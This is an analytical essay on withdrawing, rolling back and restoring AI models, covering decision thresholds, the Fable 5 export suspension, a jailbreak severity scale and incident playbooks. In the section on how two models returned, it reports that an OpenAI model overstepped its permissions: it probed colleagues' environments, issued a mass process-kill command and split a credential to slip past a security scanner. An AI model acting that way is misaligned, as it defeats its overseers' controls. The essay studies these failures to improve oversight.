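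Anthropic follows the same logic when it sends risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company knowingly blocked many legitimate biology questions because misuse could be catastrophic. A researcher whose question is flagged by mistake only gets a weaker answer, so Anthropic can act on slight suspicion.

### When the numbers are missing

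The rule gives exact limits only because the example supplies exact numbers. In practice, the bank may have little idea how often a new version is faulty. If 1 in 1,000 versions is faulty, one alarm raises p to only 2%, but if 1 in 20 is, the same alarm raises p to 49%. The bank can try a range of plausible rates and see whether they all lead to the same action. If they don't, it has good reason to choose a restriction that works tolerably well across the range.

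Two alarms can also share a cause. If a bank uses the same language model for two graders, both may wrongly flag the same harmless phrase. If the second grader raises an alarm for half, instead of 5%, of the sound versions that the first one flagged, two alarms bring p to only 25%. A human reviewer or a count from another data source would add more evidence than another copy of the grader.

The rule is harder to apply to catastrophic losses, because its result depends on an estimate of their size. If C_M is 10,000 times C_F, the limit is 0.01%. A model with a 1% chance of being faulty is far above that before any alarm, and still has about a 0.1% chance of being faulty after a clear check, so the rule would keep it out of service. If the estimated loss were 100 times smaller, the model could run after a clear check. Nobody can estimate the harm from an AI-assisted attack on a power grid that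 precisely, so the limit would be based on a guess. Requiring strong safeguards before launch, as capability thresholds do, depends less on such a guess.

A company bears most of the loss from pulling its own model, while customers and strangers bear much of the harm from a fault. Suppose the harm from missing a real fault (C_M) is ten times the loss from a false trigger (C_F), but the company would bear only a tenth of C_M. If it counted only its own losses, it would wait until the probability of a real fault (p) passed 50%, although the limit should be 9%. Officials can be biased toward pulling a model too early if the public would blame them for an attack but not for lost service.

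### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how hard it is to judge these losses in a real dispute.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
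| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The government acted on a report from Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that researchers had got Fable 5 to produce information useful for cyberattacks. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused."

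A source familiar with Anthropic gave a different account, saying that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Anthropic said at the time that officials had given it only verbal evidence. No public record settles whether Anthropic turned down a chance to repair the model before the order, as Sacks's account implies, or never had a proper chance, as the source's account implies.

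Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

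Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so some of the disruption continued after Fable 5 returned.

The suspension affected customers who had nothing to do with hacking or foreign access. In its guide for companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses with only US staff could lose service if they had built Fable 5 into their tools. Opus 4.8 remained available, but Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check their own policies, contracts and validation procedures before switching. In Britain, the member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had already been using the suspended model.

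The order also delayed security work. Organizations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair weaknesses in software lost access to it for at least two weeks. Any estimate of the attacks the order prevented has to account for those delayed repairs.

#### Was it a false trigger?

The argument that the withdrawal was unnecessary depends on whether weaker public models could find the same flaws. If they could, an attacker who lost Fable 5 lost almost nothing, so C_M was close to zero for this finding. Many outsiders thought the order was excessive. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called it "cartoonish" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). People also had a reason to doubt the administration's motives, because it had been in conflict with Anthropic for months over military use of the company's models.

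The case for caution rests on what officials knew on 12 June. Anthropic had described the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept the public from using that ability, and a trusted partner had found a way past one of them within three days. The particular flaws may have been minor, but the finding made it more likely that somebody would find a more serious gap. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that calls its product a munition should expect a government to believe it.

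Anthropic had some evidence that its safeguards did not have a more serious gap. Its own staff, outside organizations and government testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

A short suspension to examine Amazon's report was defensible, given how dangerous the underlying model could be, but the public evidence does not support keeping the model from everyone for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had said on the first day that other models could find the same flaws, and testers could have checked that claim quickly. The government could then have let Fable 5 return with a temporary block on a wider range of security requests. That would have frustrated some programmers but left hospitals and most other customers with a working model.

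Officials had no established procedure for making that choice. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that the government collect reports of jailbreaks in one place, assess their severity and respond accordingly (CNAS, 2026). It also wanted federal agencies to meet model providers monthly to track whether attackers or defenders were gaining an advantage.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

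A shared measure of severity might have shortened the dispute over Fable 5. After the model returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale's five levels run from CJS-0 (no severity) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

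Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | It produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the method into a working attack? | The model does most of the work |
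| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the method? | It is already public or very easy to find |

They add the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and assign CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is.

Assessors may raise the provisional level if the scores understate the danger, for instance because the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or because nobody can fix the jailbreak soon. They may not lower it. This rule keeps a company from downgrading a serious finding after scoring it, but it also prevents assessors from correcting a score that is too high. If the initial scores are right on average, the final levels will tend to be too high, which makes false triggers more likely.

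Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have scored highly, but one that leads a model to find it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that finding would also score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. Anthropic published the draft after the dispute, and the rule that a zero gain ends the scoring favors Anthropic. The rule is still reasonable, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. But once one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model of similar ability add little and so score lower, even though attackers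 can now do more than before.

Self-assessment is another weakness. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports from experience at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, that laboratories listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are and decide for themselves when to make repairs. The ban on lowering a score doesn't help if the company's first score is too low. An independent assessor would be a better safeguard, particularly for the capability gain, where a zero determines the result.

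The draft also does not say which level should take a model out of service. Anthropic has said it will begin deploying preliminary measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid. To turn the scale into triggers, a developer could promise to send affected requests to a weaker model within four hours at CJS-3, and to suspend the model at CJS-4 if it cannot block the jailbreak within one hour. These hours are invented, but customers and officials would know what to expect if a developer published limits like them.

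In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, proposed a common system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria closely resemble the ones in Anthropic's draft. The Forum modeled its system on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. As of 10 November it was still a proposal.

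The need for a common severity scale had become clearer in July, when a UK government agency found universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Kahn's *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* (2026), they appeared at least as severe as the finding that had led to the order against Fable 5. With such a scale, outsiders could check whether a government was treating two companies alike.

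### Cautious cars in a blackout

A safety measure that causes little disruption when one car uses it can cause a lot when a whole fleet uses it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

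Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and it said they passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The blackout produced so many requests that staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and would now adapt them to the fleet's current size.

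In an invented example, 50 staff who can each answer one request a minute easily keep up with 20 requests a minute. If 500 cars ask in the same minute, the last one waits ten minutes in the road. An estimate of C_F based on one car's usual wait of a few seconds would be far too low, because a blackout sets off the same trigger in hundreds of cars. A company that sends all of its chatbot's customers to human staff faces the same problem, so it has to estimate the cost of a withdrawal for the full volume of requests.

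### What users lost with GPT-4o

OpenAI learned how much people can depend on one model when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. This was a product change rather than a response to a safety trigger, but it gives some idea of how much a withdrawal can disrupt users even when they immediately get a newer model.

Many users protested, and within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. Altman later said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on for their work. Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, analyzed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, while others had grown attached to it as a companion. Losing the choice between models had also angered users and helped turn individual complaints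 into a campaign.

Protest posts show why people were upset but not how many were. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it gave a rough measure: only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates the original loss, because free users could no longer choose the model and others had had six months to move on. Even so, it suggests that the loss was severe for a small group and slight for most people, a difference that an average satisfaction score would hide.

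Users' attachment to GPT-4o made the model hard to withdraw, and may also have made it dangerous. In November 2025, seven lawsuits filed in California alleged that the model had contributed to suicides and delusions. If the allegations are right, the model was harming some of the users who would miss it most. A company that treated protest only as evidence of a model's value would then misjudge the balance between the harm of withdrawing it and the harm of keeping it. The company could give these users notice and support, which would make the withdrawal easier for them without prolonging the harm.

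### Alarms that people stop answering

False triggers also make later alarms less effective, because people learn to ignore them. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*. Of the alarms about patients' vital signs, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. The more of these non-actionable alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one.

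Doctors respond to computer reminders in a similar way. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Both studies observed ordinary work instead of assigning alarms at random, so busier shifts or sicker patients may explain part of the effect. The sepsis alerts that overwhelmed nurses in Michigan are consistent with these findings.

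In the bank's example, 85% of first alarms are false, close to the share in intensive care. Suppose staff therefore act on only 60% of alarms. A monitor that catches 90% of faults then leads to action on 54% of them. Suppose the bank instead makes the monitor less sensitive, so that it catches 80% of faults and raises false alarms on 1% of sound versions. About 45% of its alarms are then correct. If that persuades staff to act on 95% of alarms, the bank responds to 76% of faults, so the less sensitive monitor gives better protection even though it catches fewer faults.

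This means a limit can be set too low to be useful. An operator who lowers a limit to catch more faults should check that people still respond to alarms, for example by timing how long they take to open each one. Each monitor's average run length also matters, since 100 monitors that each raise a false alarm every 20 days will interrupt the staff five times a day.

### Against the harm of waiting

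Some models left in service have done a great deal of damage, so these costs don't justify the fairly high limits they otherwise would. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days around the start of 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Uncertainty can't excuse xAI's delay, because anyone could see the images on X, so the probability p that the problem was real was close to 100%. xAI only had to weigh the harm against the loss of a feature for editing pictures of real people, and the harm was plainly greater.

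In late 2025, Anthropic reported that suspected state-sponsored attackers had used Claude Code to try to break into roughly thirty organizations. The company later said in a threat report that it had found criminal groups and hacktivists running similar campaigns. The harm is serious, but pulling Claude Code to stop a few attackers would have taken it from every programmer who used it. Blocking the attackers' accounts disrupts far fewer people, as long as the company can find those accounts. Zhang and colleagues say that since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Better detection can therefore reduce the need for measures that affect every user.

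Operators should set a low limit for steps that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as sending questions on one subject to staff or restoring a recent version. Full withdrawal needs stronger evidence, unless the possible harm is severe and no smaller step would contain it. In that case, the operator should withdraw the model before investigating, but set a short deadline for the investigation so that a sound model doesn't stay out of service by default.

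Whoever sets a limit should write the estimated losses next to it, including losses to people outside the company. After each withdrawal, the operator can replace the estimates with what it measured: how many customers lost service, for how long, what they used instead, and how much work failed. The bank's $4 per conversation is a guess until its staff have taken over for a day. If the real cost is $8, the limit for the larger fault should rise from 9% to 18%.

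## How is a withdrawal carried out, and when may the model return?

The imaginary bank's rules give staff one hour to take a faulty agent out of service. They can meet that deadline only if the bank has already chosen a fallback, tested the switch and decided who may use it. O'Brien and colleagues divide the response to an incident into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, and put all three arrangements under preparation.

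### What has to exist before a trigger fires

For most customers the best fallback is an earlier version of the model. Running it requires a stored copy of its weights, servers, and a working connection to the bank's current tools and documents, which may have changed since it last ran. Suppose the agent runs on 100 servers and the bank has ten spare. Engineers load the earlier version onto the spare servers, move a tenth of the customers there, and repeat the process with the servers this frees. If each round takes 15 minutes, the whole switch takes two and a half hours. With 25 spare servers it would take one hour.

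An interruption could be dangerous for some customers, such as emergency services. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping these customers on the model through a list of exceptions, or moving them to a previous model, ordinary software or human operators. They want contracts to require such plans. They also want contracts to relax uptime guarantees during an incident, because a developer that owes penalties for every hour offline has a reason to bring a dangerous model back early.

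The shutdown switch should work even if the model and its monitoring have both failed. By November 2026 OpenAI could stop the output of its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That speed helps little if it takes an hour to find someone authorized to give the order.

"Deployment corrections" describes a hypothetical case in which a model begins hijacking other users' requests at night to get more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most customers once 3% of responses are unsatisfactory, but the trouble continues for the essential users who keep their access. By 5 a.m. the head of the security team realizes that something is seriously wrong. The chief executive and the head of information security are asleep, but the company's written plan lets the head of the security team shut the model down without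 them.

Companies can let many people stop a model but only a few restart it. On Toyota's production line, any worker could pull a cord to pause the work. In the COVID-19 vaccine trials that O'Brien and colleagues describe, either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial, but restarting it required an investigation, a recommendation from the board and regulators' agreement. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this can be slow. At the bank, the duty manager could stop the agent without anyone else's approval, but restarting it would require approval from both the head of model risk and someone who had not worked on the repair.

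The bank's plan for the first hour might look like this:

| Minutes after the trigger | Step | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Save the running configuration and recent conversations | Software |
| 0 to 10 | Order the withdrawal; if the head of customer service does not answer within five minutes, the deputy decides | Head of customer service or deputy |
| 10 to 15 | Stop new conversations and finish or undo any account change in progress | Duty engineer |
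| 15 to 60 | Move customers to staff or to the earlier version | Duty operations manager |
| By 60 | Confirm that no copy is still running, and notify customers and any regulator the law requires | Head of engineering and legal team |

The saved records will help engineers find the cause. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal, makes preserving evidence the first priority, before a preferred explanation becomes the official account.

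O'Brien and colleagues recommend notifying customers in order of need. Safety-critical customers would hear first and directly, with an explanation of their options, while an email and a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers. They also recommend training staff for likely and severe incidents, including kinds nobody has identified yet. The bank could rehearse on a quiet Sunday without warning the duty team and time each step. It might find that the deputy has left the company or that the earlier version can no longer read the account system.

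Most later research has tried to strengthen the obligation to prepare. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats these corrections as part of broader security practice and stresses that they depend on thresholds and continuous logging. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that the law require an incident regime for deployed systems. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) want Chinese developers to commit to safety policies in advance, because China's rules require assessments and incident reports but do little to prepare for emergencies. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is more specific than any of these proposals about what staff must do, and the company wrote it only after a serious incident.

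### Starting with a few users

A staged rollout gives a new version to a small group first and to everyone only if it does well. Fortune (2025) gives the example of a developer that starts with internal testers and evaluates the results before widening access. A company can also start with a random 1% of its ordinary users. The earlier version keeps serving the other 99%, so the company knows its fallback works, and a rollback affects few people.

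Suppose a new version of the bank's agent gives harmful answers in 1% of conversations and staff take three days to notice. At 40,000 conversations a day, a full launch would produce 1,200 harmful conversations in that time, while a launch to 1% of customers would produce 12.

The benefit disappears if the bank has to wait for a fixed number of cases. If one affected customer in 20 complains and the bank investigates after ten complaints, the investigation starts after 200 harmful conversations. Reaching that number would take half a day after a full launch and 50 days after a launch to 1%. Graders therefore need to watch the first users much more closely than everyone else. They could read all 400 of the new version's daily conversations, which would give them a 98% chance of seeing the fault on the first day.

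Running two versions side by side also helps the bank find out why violations are rising. If they rise among users of both versions, customers have probably started asking different questions. If they rise only among users of the new version, that version is probably the cause. The bank still has to measure the right thing, which OpenAI did not do in its trial of the flattering GPT-4o update.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, told Fortune that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. This objection is strong where a single successful misuse could be catastrophic. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only one conversation, and can open many accounts to get into the first 1% of users. For such risks, the developer should choose the first users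 instead of drawing them at random. OpenAI planned to give Astra first to a small group of testers, according to Inzonex's *OpenAI names Astra as its first model at the Critical cybersecurity threshold*.

### What a rollback does not undo

Many assistants save notes about their users and add them to later conversations. If a flattering version saved a note calling a user's risky business plan brilliant, the earlier version will receive that note after the rollback and may build on it. A company can label each note with the version that wrote it and hide the faulty version's notes until someone has checked them. This also hides accurate information, such as a change of address.

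Prompts cause a similar problem, because businesses adjust them to the model version they use. A long prompt may not fit into an earlier version that accepts less text. A prompt that corrects a habit found only in the newer version may make the older one worse. A business can avoid this by storing a matching prompt with each fallback version and testing the two together regularly.

Agents may be in the middle of a task when the model is withdrawn. Before Fable 5 went out of service, the payments company Stripe had used it to overhaul 50 million lines of code in one day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A shutdown halfway through such a job could leave parts of the code that no longer work together. The developer can let tasks finish if the fault is minor, such as rudeness, but should immediately stop an agent that is exceeding its permissions. For faults in between, it can stop the agent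 at the next checkpoint, if the agent regularly saves a record of what it has done and what remains. Whoever takes over should check that record, because the faulty model wrote it.

Copies of the model may also run on other companies' computers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep a record of every host and make partners agree to follow a withdrawal decision. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic restored it on its own services first and promised to re-enable it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. A delay between hosts causes little harm when a model is returning but could be serious when a developer is withdrawing it.

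The earlier version may have its own faults. In the case of the model that hijacked requests, the company leaves its earlier models switched off until it knows whether they could do the same. An older version may also be easier to attack, because hackers have had longer to study it. If the bank's new agent misquotes fees but its predecessor can be tricked into revealing account details, human staff are the safer fallback. The bank should list the known faults of each version it keeps and retest them when it learns of a new kind of attack.

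A developer cannot switch off copies of published weights on other people's machines. But a service with many users usually runs in a large data center, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could help trace and shut down dangerous models there. This would not stop small copies running on private hardware.

### Why returning should be harder than staying

O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for returning a model that could cause a catastrophe to service, with extensive testing that ideally involves outsiders, but they leave the specific requirements open. If staff can count how often a fault occurs, they can calculate part of those requirements.

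Suppose the bank uses a single limit for withdrawal and return. It pulls its agent after a day with eight or more violations in 2,000 graded conversations, and puts it back after any day with fewer than eight. While the agent is out of service, it runs in shadow mode, drafting answers that only the graders see.

An agent at the unacceptable rate averages six violations a day and reaches eight on about one day in four. The bank would withdraw it nearly six times a month and usually bring it back a day later. The agent would be in service three-quarters of the time, even though it was faulty throughout. A thermostat avoids this kind of switching back and forth by using two temperatures, for example turning the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C.

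The bank could instead require no more than 15 violations in 10,000 graded conversations. That is a rate of 0.15%, compared with 0.4% at the daily withdrawal limit, and the sample is five times larger.

| Agent's true violation rate | Chance of returning after one day under the single limit | Chance of passing the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (approved) | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 95% | 16% |
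| 0.3% (unacceptable) | 74% | 0.2% |

The bank also has more reason to doubt an agent it has just withdrawn. If it believes there is a 75% chance that the agent is still at the unacceptable rate, a single day below the limit lowers that chance to only 69%. Passing the stricter test lowers it to 0.6%.

A strict test for return costs money when the agent turns out to be sound. At 2,000 conversations a day, the test takes five days, and staff cover at $160,000 a day would bring the bill to $800,000. With a good fallback, such as an earlier version that can serve customers at an extra $16,000 a day, the same wait would cost $80,000. The bank could also shorten the test by hiring more graders.

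Mistakes that build up over several replies may not appear in shadow mode, because customers respond to what the staff wrote and never see the agent's drafts. Even after the agent passes, it should therefore return to only 1% of customers at first.

The governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme with two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the scheme as setting a higher bar for resuming than for triggering action. But the scheme does not define which safeguards would be adequate for each capability.

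That missing definition is the hardest part. The bank can repair its agent until the agent gives less investment advice, but a laboratory may want to keep a model's hacking ability and control it with safeguards. The laboratory then has to decide how good the safeguards must be. METR (2025) found no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk.

### How two models returned

In 2026, OpenAI restored internal access to the long-running model that had acted outside its permissions, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 after the government's export order.

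OpenAI tested its new monitoring by recreating a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried and failed to enter other employees' computing environments. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill in its environment, but the command timed out. OpenAI does not explain whether its severity ratings reflect what happened or what could have happened, which differ greatly for that command.

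Researchers from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both Fable 5's safeguards from before the suspension and its new ones. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

| | OpenAI's long-running model | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested | OpenAI | Anthropic and a government center |
| Published result | More unwanted actions caught, with no count | Reported jailbreak blocked in over 99% of cases; no figures from the government's tests |
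| Who allowed the return | OpenAI | US government |
| Users on return | Limited internal group | The public |
| Criterion published beforehand | None cited | None cited |

Fable 5 had the better process in one respect, because people outside the company tested it. But if its old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the tests do not explain why the model was too dangerous on 12 June but could return on 1 July. Relations between Anthropic and the government may have mattered too. Shortly before the return, an administration source told Axios that Anthropic "has worked positively with the government". *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce. Without a published criterion, outsiders cannot tell how much the decision depended on test results.

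### A standard nobody had seen

*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* criticizes OpenAI for judging its safeguards by a standard it had never published. OpenAI didn't say what share of unwanted actions its monitor caught, or what figure would have kept the model out of use. The post finds the same problem in OpenAI's rule for models with critical hacking ability, which halts development until the company has specified safeguards that "would meet a Critical standard". The post calls this circular, because a committee could follow the process perfectly and outsiders still wouldn't know what the standard is.

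The post also points out that OpenAI had switched the safeguards off during the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed one day after describing the model's return. OpenAI did this deliberately to test the model's hacking ability, so the incident does not show that the safeguards failed and is weaker evidence against the return than it may seem. It does show that approving a model with its safeguards on provides no assurance about what the model will do without them.

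A company that could use only tests written before the failure might never be able to bring a model back. OpenAI's own account gives the best reason: "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". When a security scanner blocked the long-running model for using a login credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled it later. Nobody could reasonably have had a test for that trick ready.

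That reply justifies writing new tests after a failure, but not leaving the pass mark open until the results are in. Once OpenAI knew what had gone wrong, it could have stated how many situations it would replay, what share of the unwanted actions the monitor had to catch, and who would rate the severity of the rest. None of this requires predicting the next failure. An independent person could have done the rating. Under the process in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders reviews safeguards against severe risks and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

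OpenAI has since moved some way toward the critics' position. In August, it described the isolation requirements that its paused research workloads had to meet before resuming. It was clearing the workloads one at a time, and a significant number were still on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The framework for this documentation, which OpenAI was still writing, concerns training and would not by itself settle when a withdrawn product may return.

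### What old failures cannot test

A replay can show whether new safeguards would have stopped an old failure, but it takes more runs than one might expect. Suppose the bank recreates 50 conversations in which its agent discouraged customers from reporting fraud. A model's answers vary, so the agent repeats the failure in only 20 of them, and the new monitor catches all 20. The bank can then be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least 86% of such failures. The other 30 conversations don't test the monitor, because they contain no failure to catch. OpenAI warns that its own replays had this problem.

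The result is weaker still if engineers built the monitor from the same 50 conversations, because it may have learned to recognize little beyond those examples. If the bank has five kinds of failure on record, it could reduce this problem by building the monitor from four and testing it on the fifth. OpenAI did find, though it published no figures, that when its models improved on tests drawn from real incidents, they also behaved more safely in use. This suggests some of the improvement carries over to new situations.

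Statisticians have a way to estimate how many failures will be of a new kind. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next failure belongs to a type nobody has recorded is roughly

number of types seen exactly once / total number of failures seen.

If the bank has recorded 40 failures and ten of those are each the only one of their type, about a quarter of future failures will be of types it has not seen. Passing all 40 replays would not change that estimate. The formula assumes that failures keep arising in the same way, which a repair may change, and it leaves out any kind of failure the bank cannot detect.

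The bank should therefore treat the replay as a minimum requirement. It could also pay outside testers who have not seen the repair to look for new faults, then return the agent to 1% of customers for a week and 10% for the next, with lower limits than usual for withdrawing it again. If the old fault reappears, another replay of the same conversations would prove little. Where no reliable repair exists, O'Brien and colleagues say the company should consider retiring the model.
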